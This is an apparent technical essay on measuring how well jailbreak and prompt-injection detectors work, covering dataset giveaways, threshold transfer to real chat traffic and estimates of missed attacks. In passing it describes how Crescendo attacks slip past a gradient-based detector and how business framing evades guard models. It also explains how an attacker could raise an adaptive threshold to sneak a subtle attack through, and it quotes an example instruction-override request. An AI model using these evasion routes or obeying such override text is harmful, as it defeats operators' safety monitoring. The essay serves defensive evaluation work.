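Researchers in network security met this problem more than twenty years ago. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes a test of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The evaluators simulated the traffic of a government site with hundreds of users and launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types. McHugh objected in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that they had published relatively little about how they validated their test data.

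Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, then built a detector that "could not possibly work". It examined one byte of each network packet that opened a connection and raised an alarm if the byte's value had never occurred in attack-free training traffic. Using the third byte of the sender's address, it caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the original evaluation had caught 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms.

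The trick worked because connections in the simulated training traffic came from only 29 outside addresses, and benign test traffic rarely included new ones. Real traffic that Mahoney and Chan collected from a university server came from 24,924 outside addresses. When they mixed this traffic into the training and test data, the same rule caught no attacks.

A second giveaway was the time-to-live value, a counter that limits how many routers a packet can pass through. Brugger (2007), in *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful*, reports that it was 126 or 253 in all malicious packets and 127 or 254 in almost all benign ones. The word "all" is probably an exaggeration, because the one-byte detector caught 24 of the 177 attacks when it used this value, though it raised only four false alarms. Mahoney and Chan believe the difference arose because the attacks and the background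 traffic came from different physical machines. A synthetic dataset has much the same flaw if different language models write its attacks and its benign conversations.

The simulated traffic was also too clean. Every benign mail connection began with the usual greeting, and only two kinds of attack omitted it. On the real server, 3% of mail connections lacked the greeting. The real web requests even included a header with "Connection" misspelled.

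Mahoney and Chan proposed keeping the simulated attacks but adding real background traffic. They tested this on LERAD, a more serious detector that learns rules about normal connections. At 100 false alarms, it caught 87 attacks in the simulated data and 30 in one of the mixed sets. The share of detections they judged to have a plausible explanation rose from 56% to 83%.

This remedy needs a change before it suits a conversation classifier. LERAD learns only from traffic presumed to be normal, so adding real traffic widens the range of traffic it accepts as normal. A classifier trained on both classes could use the difference between real benign text and generated attacks as a new giveaway. The benign class should therefore contain both real conversations and conversations generated by the model that wrote the attacks.

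Brugger still found the DARPA data useful for measuring the true-positive rate of Snort, which looks for known attack patterns, but called any false-positive results "meaningless". Much the same applies to generated conversations, which are useful for measuring a detector's true-positive rate if it isn't relying on a giveaway, but not for measuring its false-positive rate.

### How turn count produced a near-perfect score

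Ozmen and Majumdar found a severe giveaway in their own conversations. They ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks against four language models, using goals from three public collections. Of these attacks, 69.6% succeeded. They then tried to predict from the course of a conversation whether the attack would succeed.

Both classes in this task consist of attacks, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that the method can separate attacks from benign conversations.

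Their method turns each message into a list of up to 4,096 numbers, based on either word frequencies or a sentence embedding. Each list is treated as a point, so the conversation becomes a path through the points. Seven features describe the path, including its total length, the straight-line distance from start to end, the average step, and how much the distance from its centre varies. Six more describe changes over time, such as the longest run of steps on which a coordinate never rises. The program computes the features for the whole conversation and separately for the user's and the assistant's messages, then passes them all to a logistic regression or boosted trees.

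The classifiers' AUC was 0.991, and it stayed there after Ozmen and Majumdar removed the number of turns from the features. Every failed attack lasted eight turns, because the attacker gives up only then, while successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average. Removing a giveaway does little good if other features still reflect it, and here the classifiers could use path length instead, because a path grows longer with each message.

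To remove the effect of length, they used only conversations with at least six turns and cut each one to its first six. This left 2,926 conversations, of which 21.9% were successes. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the classifier and how the messages were represented. The best combination caught 68% of the successes with a precision of 32%, which implies that it also flagged about 40% of the failures.

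Their mathematical analysis estimates how much of the original result was due to length. If a combined score has a normal distribution with the same spread in both classes, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.991 gives d = 3.35, and an AUC of 0.70 gives d = 0.74. The squares of independent contributions add up, so the features other than length account for 0.74² / 3.35², or about 5%, and length for the other 95%. This is only a rough estimate. The failed attacks all have exactly the same number of turns, which is far from a normal distribution, and the two AUCs come from different sets of conversations.

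With only the first two turns of the same conversations, the AUC was still 0.61, modestly above chance, against 0.49 for Llama Guard 4. The comparison favours the new method because Ozmen and Majumdar trained it to predict attack success, while Llama Guard is built to classify harmful content. They also used only conversations that reached a sixth turn, which an operator can't know at the second turn. The published percentages imply that only about 12% of the successful attacks met this condition, so the successes they tested were unusually slow.

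Some of the remaining signal may be another giveaway. The attack success rate ranged from 48% to 81% across target models, so a classifier that recognised the target's writing style could beat chance without learning anything about attacks. Ozmen and Majumdar do not establish whether the signal comes from the attacker's behaviour or from how the targets respond.

### Classifying on length alone

Several quick tests can reveal giveaways before anyone relies on a result. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) apply a list of these tests to their own company's detector on 16 public datasets. A developer's own evaluation is weak evidence that a product works, but the list is a useful example of what to check.

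The simplest test is to train a small classifier on only the number of messages, their total length and the average length of the user's messages. A decision tree is suitable because it can separate out attacks that all have a middling length. If length doesn't give the attacks away, the AUC should be close to 0.5 and the TPR at a 95% TNR close to 5%. If length alone catches 35% of attacks at that TNR and the full classifier catches 58%, much of the full classifier's success may come from length.

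The evaluator can then pair each attack with a benign conversation of similar length, discard the unpaired conversations and repeat the comparison. Cutting all conversations to the same number of messages is riskier because it may remove the attack, which sometimes comes only in the last message.

Goehausen and Sousa instead calculate the correlation between conversation length and the detector's score, and treat a correlation above 0.3 or below -0.3 as a warning. They also calculate it for each dataset, since opposite correlations can cancel out when the datasets are combined. It also helps to calculate the correlation among benign conversations alone. If long benign conversations score higher than short ones, users who write a lot will probably get more false alarms.

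### Shuffling the labels

For this test, the evaluator shuffles the labels among the conversations and repeats every step that uses them, including the choice of keywords, the training and the final test. Shuffling removes any real link between the labels and the text, so the result should be no better than chance. With 100 attacks and 200 benign conversations in the test set, the AUC of a single run can easily fall anywhere between 0.43 and 0.57, so the average of twenty or more runs is more informative.

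An average of 0.65 would mean that information about the test labels had leaked into the detector. This can happen if someone chooses the keywords by comparing attacks with benign conversations in the whole dataset before splitting it. But a result at chance doesn't rule out giveaways in the data, because shuffling also breaks the connection between the labels and length, topic or style.

In their routine check, Goehausen and Sousa shuffle the labels only after the detector has made its predictions. Shuffled labels match finished predictions only by chance, so the AUC would have been about 0.51 with or without a leak. They mention a version that retrains the detector, but it isn't part of the routine check.

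### Removing near-duplicates

Hu and colleagues removed a test conversation if it was identical to a training conversation or shared its first two or more messages, its last two or more messages, its first user message or its final user message. These rules catch exact copies but not paraphrases. They may also remove ordinary conversations that open with "hello" or end with "thanks", which would make the benign set a little less typical.

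To find less exact copies, a program can compare short runs of characters:

similarity = runs that occur in both texts / runs that occur in either text

If two conversations each have 1,000 different five-character runs and share 900 of them, their similarity is 900 / 1,100, or 0.82. Goehausen and Sousa group texts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more and keep each group on one side of the split. They do this only as a check, and their headline results come from a split without the grouping.

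Two conversations from the same script can follow the same plan but share few phrases, so the evaluator should record which script, topic and goal produced each conversation and keep related ones in the same part of the data split. Ozmen and Majumdar ran two attacks for each goal but don't mention keeping each pair together.

If the detection rate falls from 58% to 44% once the test set contains no conversations related to those in the training set, the higher figure partly reflected memorization. Near-duplicates with opposite labels need checking because they may be either labelling errors or deliberately written pairs. Deliberate pairs should stay in the dataset, with both conversations on the same side of the split.

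### Holding out whole sources

A stricter test leaves whole sources out of training, as *When Benchmarks Lie* does with datasets. In a synthetic set, a source can be a script, a public collection or the language model that wrote the text. Goehausen and Sousa found that their detector did substantially worse on the ILION-Bench dataset when they left that dataset out of training, and they attribute the drop to the dataset's role-playing structure.

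Many sources contain only attacks or only benign conversations, so leaving out one source at a time gives only a TPR or only an FPR. The evaluator can leave out one attack source and one benign source together. It is better to have two language models each write both classes, then train the detector on the first model's conversations and test it on the second's. A detector that catches 58% of attacks at a 5% FPR on the first model's conversations but only 20% on the second's has probably learned the first model's style.

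Another quick check is to train a classifier to tell two benign sources apart. An AUC near 1 shows that their topics or styles are easy to recognise. If attacks and benign conversations come from sources that differ this much, a high detection rate is hard to interpret.

### Writing matched pairs

The most laborious test uses pairs of conversations that differ only in intent. The evaluator writes a benign conversation, then changes as little as possible to turn it into an attack. For example, the benign user might ask the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions about layout and answer in a table, while the attacker asks it to ignore its earlier instructions about safety and answer without limits. Someone who doesn't know the labels should check that the difference is clear.

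The result is the share of pairs in which the detector scores the attack higher, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. If a detector ranks 70 of 100 pairs correctly, the 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 79%. A detector with an AUC of 0.95 on the whole set but only 55% on the pairs is probably separating attacks mostly by topic, length or style.

Pairs like this one also directly test what a classifier adds to keyword rules. A pattern for "ignore" followed by "instructions" matches both versions, so a keyword count that uses only this pattern scores the two equally in every such pair and gets exactly 50%.

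The evaluator can also keep the intent and change the style, by having the model that wrote the attacks reword a set of benign conversations. Their scores should stay roughly the same. If the scores rise sharply, the detector is reacting to the model's writing style.

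## Carrying the measured rates over to real traffic

Synthetic benign conversations can pass every check for giveaways and still be too easy to classify. If real users' harmless conversations score higher than the synthetic ones, a threshold chosen on the test set will flag more of them than the operator intended. Threshold transfer, or applying an old threshold unchanged to new data, works only when benign scores have similar distributions in both datasets, which they did not in several recent experiments.

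### The same attacks against synthetic and real benign conversations

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) scored one set of attacks against two benign sets. The attacks are 537 conversations in which people tried to jailbreak a model over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the first benign set, 183 conversations about everyday subjects such as cooking and travel, most of them two turns long. The second set has 2,000 real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, sampled to match the attacks in length.

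Their detector extends GradSafe, which reads the internals of a language model. To score a text, GradSafe takes three steps:

1. It adds the word "Sure" after the text, as though the model had begun to comply.
2. It calculates the gradient, which shows how the model's internal weights would have to change to make that reply more likely.
3. It compares this gradient with the average gradient for a set of known unsafe prompts. The closer the match, the higher the score.

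Sheta and colleagues score a conversation by scoring every run of a chosen number of consecutive user messages, such as three, and keeping the highest score. In another version, they score all the user messages together as one text. Neither version includes the assistant's answers.

| Text scored at once | Benign set | AUC | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three user messages | Synthetic | 0.98 | 8.7% |
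| Three user messages | WildChat | 0.76 | 90.9% |
| All user messages | Synthetic | 0.98 | 15.3% |
| All user messages | WildChat | 0.74 | 90.7% |

The last column uses the thresholds that gave the highest F1 score on the synthetic set. For three messages, the published F1 implies that the detector caught about 525 of the 537 attacks, or 98%, at that threshold. Both tests use the same attacks, so the detection rate is still 98% with WildChat as the benign set, but the detector also flags 91% of the benign conversations, which is hardly better than flagging everything.

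Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but loses most of the detections. At an FPR of 10% on WildChat, the three-message version catches 40% of the attacks, and scoring all the messages together catches 32%. The best version, which scores one message at a time, has an AUC of 0.81 and catches 51%.

Choosing the threshold by F1 made the transfer worse. Attacks outnumber benign conversations almost three to one in the synthetic set, so maximising F1 gives a low threshold that misses few attacks. A threshold chosen for a 95% TNR would have been higher and flagged fewer WildChat conversations. The choice of threshold explains only part of the decline, because the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also fell.

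### Automated attacks and a second model

All these results use gradients from Llama 3.1 8B and attacks written by people. Sheta and colleagues also ran Crescendo, the automated attack that builds up from harmless questions, and kept the 149 attempts that a scoring model scored as successful. In another test, they used the human-written attacks with gradients from Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives the AUC against the same 2,000 WildChat conversations.

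| Attacks | Model | One message at a time | Three messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Crescendo | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Human-written | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

An AUC of 0.31 means a successful Crescendo attack usually scored lower than an ordinary conversation. The attacker's messages are polite and neutral, and the harmful content tends to appear in the model's answers, which the detector doesn't read. Length may also contribute, because a longer conversation has more chances to produce a high maximum score. The Crescendo attacks average about three user messages, while the WildChat sample matches the length of the longer human-written attacks.

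With Qwen, the detector was barely better than chance and caught less than 15% of the human-written attacks at an FPR of 10%. A threshold set on Llama and the synthetic conversations flagged 39% to 83% of WildChat, depending on how many messages the detector scored at once. Scoring all the messages together worked worst for Llama and best for Qwen.

Sheta and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, on the human-written attacks. It caught 8% of them at an FPR of 10%. This result is weak evidence of its normal performance, because they withheld the assistant's answers, which it is designed to read.

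### What could have produced the 91%

The synthetic set is small, but sampling error can't explain the difference. Sixteen false positives in 183 conversations are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 14%.

Length is a more serious objection, because the short synthetic conversations had fewer chances to score high. It may explain some of the fall in AUC, but it can't explain most of the rise in false alarms. The WildChat sample of 2,000 conversations includes 740 with only two or three user messages. The detector flagged 1,817 of the 2,000, so even if it flagged all 1,260 longer conversations, it also flagged at least 557 of the short ones, or 75%.

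Some of the WildChat conversations treated as benign are attacks. Sheta and colleagues noticed jailbreak templates in their sample and left them in as part of real traffic. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) counted 9,845 uses of seven well-known jailbreak prompts in *WildChat*, the paper that introduced the corpus. If each use was in a different conversation, those seven prompts alone account for about 0.9% of the corpus. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) found 54 jailbreaks among roughly 19,700 WildChat prompts, or 0.3%, in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They read only the 1,200 prompts that had drawn a toxic answer from a test model, so they would have missed most failed attempts.

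Attacks in the benign set inflate the measured FPR much more at a strict threshold than at a loose one. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 conversations were attacks and the detector flagged them all at the loose threshold. The FPR among the other 1,800 would still be 1,617 / 1,800, or 90%. At the threshold that flags 10%, however, the detector flags only 200 conversations. If 100 of them were attacks, the true FPR would be 100 / 1,800, or 5.6%. The operator could then lower the threshold and catch more than the published 51%.

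WildChat is also not a sample of any particular operator's traffic. Zhao and colleagues collected it between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without an account, to people who agreed to have their chats published. In a sample of the English conversations, 62% opened with a request for writing help and only 7% with a request about code. Ten percent of all user messages triggered at least one of two automatic toxicity filters, mostly for sexual content. A bank's support assistant would receive very different messages, so its false-positive rate could be much lower, or perhaps higher if customers paste in long documents.

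### Thresholds carried over by other detectors

The 91% is not an estimate for keyword lists or word-frequency classifiers, because neither uses gradients. Corll's keyword formula flagged only 1.2% of the WildChat conversations it was run on. Tehabsim and colleagues provide closer evidence for simple learned detectors. Their comparison includes a logistic regression, although its features are a language model's activations. It also includes a detector that uses only perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model.

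Each threshold was set to flag 5% of prompts like those in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, using 200 of its prompts. It was then applied to ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts. The table shows the resulting FPR on ToxicChat, then the average TPR over twelve families of jailbreaks at the Dolly threshold, and finally the same average at a threshold chosen for a 5% FPR on ToxicChat.

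| Language model | Regression: FPR | Regression: TPR, old and new threshold | Perplexity: FPR | Perplexity: TPR, old and new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95%, 71% | 16.2% | 34%, 25% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88%, 68% | 12.2% | 29%, 23% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 77%, 51% | 13.8% | 36%, 21% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 77%, 40% | 17.4% | 23%, 12% |

The false-positive rate was two to four times the target. Reporting the TPR at the old threshold as "TPR at 5% FPR" would overstate the true value by 5 to 36 percentage points.

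The Dolly thresholds also flagged more than 5% of WildChat prompts in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. GradSafe, the method that Sheta and colleagues extended, flagged between 10% and 29%. Those rates are high but far below 91%, so the F1 threshold and the very clean synthetic conversations probably contributed to the 91% rate along with the gradients.

Tehabsim and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. With only 200 prompts to set a threshold, chance could have raised an FPR to about 9%, but most of the FPRs were higher than that. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly. An operator without their own traffic would do better to start from public chats than from curated instructions.

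A detector can flag every conversation or none, depending on the benchmark used to set its threshold. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a conversation detector that flagged all 120 benign conversations in a sample with a threshold of 0.018, set on one benchmark. With thresholds of 0.994 and 0.643, set on two versions of another benchmark, it flagged none of about 1,000 conversations from ShareGPT. A second detector, with its own thresholds set on the same two versions, flagged 12% and 20% of the ShareGPT conversations.

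Rates can also fall on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's traffic. Both are meant to detect help with weapons of mass destruction, which may have been even rarer in Anthropic's traffic than in WildChat. Because the error can go in either direction, adding a standard safety margin can't correct for it.

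### Attacks that are missing from the test set

Detection rates may also fail to carry over to real traffic, because the attacks there may not resemble the ones in the test. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models, which are language models trained to classify requests as safe or harmful. The test has 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, many of which put a harmful request in a business or research setting. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones.

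Accuracy is hard to interpret here because 135 of the 145 new prompts are attacks, so flagging every prompt would score 93%. Qwen3Guard's detection rate, estimated from the published totals, was about 90% on the public attacks and between 29% and 36% on the new ones, so its drop in accuracy reflects a real drop in detection.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it isn't a good detector, since it passed only 66% of the benign prompts in the full test.

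Young suspects that some models had seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that the test can't prove it. The new prompts also differ in style, and Young wrote them expecting such framing to work. In one example, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to a company's vendor database, and plenty of honest people ask similar questions. With only ten new benign prompts, the test can't show whether a model that caught more of these attacks would also flag ordinary business questions. The small sample also leaves a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and every attack is a single message.

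Piet and colleagues trained a detector on attacks and benign prompts from one month of 2023 and tested it on the following nine months. The share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Most of the attacks combine a harmful request with one of 76 jailbreak templates from a website. The researchers used the votes each template received to simulate when people would use it, so the real rate of change could be faster or slower.

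Attackers also adapt to whatever detector they face. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that improved detectors at Google did little to reduce the success of these adaptive attacks.

### Setting the threshold on live traffic

An operator can avoid threshold transfer from a test set by choosing the threshold on the traffic itself.

1. Run the detector on live conversations without blocking anything, and save every score. A full week covers both working days and the weekend.
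2. Set the threshold so that the detector flags the chosen share of conversations. With 20,000 conversations and a target of 5%, it goes between the 1,000th and 1,001st highest scores.
3. Freeze the threshold and check the flag rate on the next week's conversations.
4. Label random samples of the flagged and the unflagged conversations. The people who label them shouldn't see the scores.
5. Repeat the process when the product, its users or the underlying model changes.

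Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller version of this check in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper on Anthropic's first generation of these detectors. They chose thresholds that limited the false-positive rate on WildChat, then measured refusals on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. The detectors raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

A keyword count can reach only a few flag rates on live traffic too, so an operator comparing it with a classifier should set the classifier to match those rates.

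### Why unlabelled traffic is enough at 5%

Real traffic has no labels, so the operator knows what share of all conversations the detector flags but not what share of the benign ones. When attacks are rare, the two are almost the same. With b as the base rate,

flag rate = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

and therefore

FPR = (flag rate − b × TPR) / (1 − b)

The TPR is unknown, but it must be between 0 and 1, and those two values give the highest and lowest possible FPR. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack and the detector flags 5% of conversations, the FPR is at most 0.05 / 0.999, or 5.0%, and at least (0.05 − 0.001) / 0.999, or 4.9%. With fewer attacks, the range is narrower.

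| Flag rate | Lowest possible FPR | Highest possible FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |

In the last row, the detector flags exactly as many conversations as there are attacks. The flag rate would be the same whether every flag were correct or every flag were a false alarm. The operator still has an upper limit on the FPR, but doesn't know how close the true FPR is to that limit.

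Labelling the flagged conversations solves this, because a low rate produces few flags and many of them may be attacks. Suppose the detector flags 1,000 of a million conversations, and three quarters of a labelled sample of those flags are benign. The FPR is then about 0.075%.

The calculation assumes that at most one conversation in 1,000 is an attack. If 1% of conversations were attacks, a flag rate of 5% would mean an FPR between 4.0% and 5.1%. Zhao and colleagues' count of jailbreak prompts suggests that a free chatbot without accounts could come close to 1%. To support a limit of 0.1%, an operator would have to label about 3,700 random conversations and find no attacks. A labeler who overlooks attacks will make the base rate seem lower than it is.

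### When the flag rate moves

After the threshold is frozen, a change in the flag rate can mean that benign conversations have changed or that an attack is under way. Suppose a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% starts flagging 8% of conversations. If attacks have risen to about 4% of traffic, 40% of the flags are correct. If a new feature has instead changed what harmless users write, only about 1% are correct. Labelling 100 flags would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

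A program that automatically raises the threshold to bring the flag rate back to 5% is dangerous for the same reason. A wave of attacks would push up the threshold, and more of them would get through. Someone who knew about the adjustment could send many obvious attacks to raise the threshold so that a subtle one would go undetected.

Even a harmless change in traffic, such as longer inputs, can raise the false-positive rate. Kramár and colleagues trained detectors of cyberattack requests on short prompts and found that one common design raised too many false alarms on long ones. A service that begins to accept whole documents will therefore probably need a new threshold, and possibly a different detector.

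A detector can also learn from new traffic. Piet's team retrained theirs every week on the detector's own labels instead of new human ones. At an FPR of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed attacks from about 4% to 0.3%. The method works when each new attack looks enough like an old one for the detector to label it correctly. A completely new kind of attack would enter the training data labeled as benign, so the team also built a separate monitor for unfamiliar attacks.

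### Why missed attacks are hard to count

Measuring the TPR on traffic is much harder than measuring the FPR, because the operator has to find the attacks that the detector missed. In the earlier example of a million conversations with 1,000 attacks, a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% would miss 200 attacks, and the operator would have to find them among about 949,000 unflagged conversations.

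| | Attacks | Benign | One attack in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 49,950 | 63 conversations |
| Let through | 200 | 949,050 | 4,750 conversations |

To find ten missed attacks by random sampling, an operator would have to read about 47,500 of the conversations the detector let through. A more realistic sample of 5,000 would contain one missed attack on average, with a 35% chance of containing none. Finding none would still be compatible with about 700 missed attacks. Even if the operator knew that exactly 800 flags were correct, the TPR could then be anywhere between 53% and 100%.

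### Sampling where the misses are likely to be

Stratified sampling divides the conversations into groups and labels a larger share of the groups that probably contain more missed attacks. The estimate for all the groups together is

missed attacks = sum over groups of (conversations in group × attacks found / conversations labelled)

Suppose that 150 of the 200 missed attacks are among the 50,000 conversations that scored just below the threshold, and that the other 50 are scattered over the remaining 899,250. The operator labels 2,500 conversations from each group. The first sample will contain seven or eight attacks on average, and each counts as 20 attacks in the estimate for the whole group. The second sample will usually contain none, but any attack found there counts as about 360.

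The estimate averages out to the true figure of 200 missed attacks, but a single attempt rarely comes close to it. In 87% of attempts the second sample contains no attack, so the estimate is typically about 150. In most of the others it is about 510. The standard error is about 145 missed attacks, which is lower than the 195 for a simple random sample of 5,000 but still large relative to the true figure.

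*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) refines the method by also sampling conversations unequally within each group. The refined method more often draws conversations that look likely to be errors, and gives each of them a smaller weight in the estimate to compensate. The estimate is unbiased as long as every possible error has some chance of being drawn.

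They tested this on six datasets. For a classifier of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way gave about one-ninth the mean squared error of 100 random labels. For a breast cancer dataset, unequal selection without groups was slightly worse than random sampling, but unequal selection with groups was better. Neither method was always better, and a bad guess about where the errors are can cancel the gain. Their rarest errors made up 0.44% of the data, about twenty times the share of missed attacks in the example.

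A second detector that works differently is a better guide to where the misses are than the detector's own score. Attacks that the detector is confident are harmless get low scores, so an operator guided by the score would label few of them. Sheta's successful Crescendo attacks would mostly fall in that group. An operator testing a classifier can form one group from the conversations that match a keyword, and another from those in which the model gave a harmful answer. Piet and colleagues used harmful answers in this way to find the jailbreaks in WildChat, and had to read 1,200 prompts instead of nearly 20,000. Some of the remaining conversations also need labels, because skipping them would always leave their attacks out of the estimate and make the TPR look too high.

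### Planted attacks and user reports

Planting known attacks in the live system avoids the search. If the detector catches 320 of 400 planted attacks, its TPR on them is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 76% to 84%. The test also covers parts of the system that an offline evaluation leaves out, such as a step that truncates long messages before they reach the detector.

That 80% applies only to attacks that the tester thought of. If the attacks come from public collections, the detector's training data may include them or similar ones, and the estimate will probably be too high. With public prompts as the planted attacks, Qwen3Guard would have appeared to catch nine attacks in ten, but it caught only about a third of Young's new ones. Writing new attacks reduces this bias, but may make the estimate too low if the writer tries harder than most attackers do. Planted conversations also need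 a hidden marker so that they can be excluded from the flag rate and the training data.

User reports can reveal attacks that nobody at the company anticipated. They are most useful for indirect injections, where the victim may notice that an assistant sent an email nobody asked for. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot has little reason to report it, and an injection that quietly copies data may leave nothing for the victim to notice. The reported attacks are therefore mostly the visible and harmful ones.

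Reports become even less representative once the detector starts to block conversations. A blocked attack does no harm, so nobody reports it, and nearly all the reported attacks will be ones that the detector missed. A TPR calculated from these reports would be close to zero even for an excellent detector. While the detector runs without blocking, its verdicts don't affect which attacks people report, so reports from that period are a fairer sample, though there are unlikely to be many.

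### Comparing two detectors without knowing the number of attacks

An operator who only wants to know whether a classifier catches more attacks than a keyword list doesn't have to count the attacks that both missed. When both detectors run on the same traffic, the total number of attacks cancels out:

TPR of classifier / TPR of keyword list = attacks among the classifier's flags / attacks among the keyword list's flags

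Both detectors should flag the same share of conversations. If that share is 5%, their FPRs will be nearly equal. The operator needs to label only the conversations that one detector flagged and the other didn't, because attacks caught by both add equally to each detector's count. These labels show which detector catches more attacks and by how many, but not the ratio of their TPRs.

The comparison still requires a lot of labelling. Suppose each method raises 50,000 flags, and 580 of the classifier's flags and 290 of the keyword list's are attacks. Random samples of 2,000 flags from each would contain about 23 and 12 attacks, a difference close to what chance could produce. A lower flag rate reduces the labelling needed, because attacks make up a larger share of the flags.
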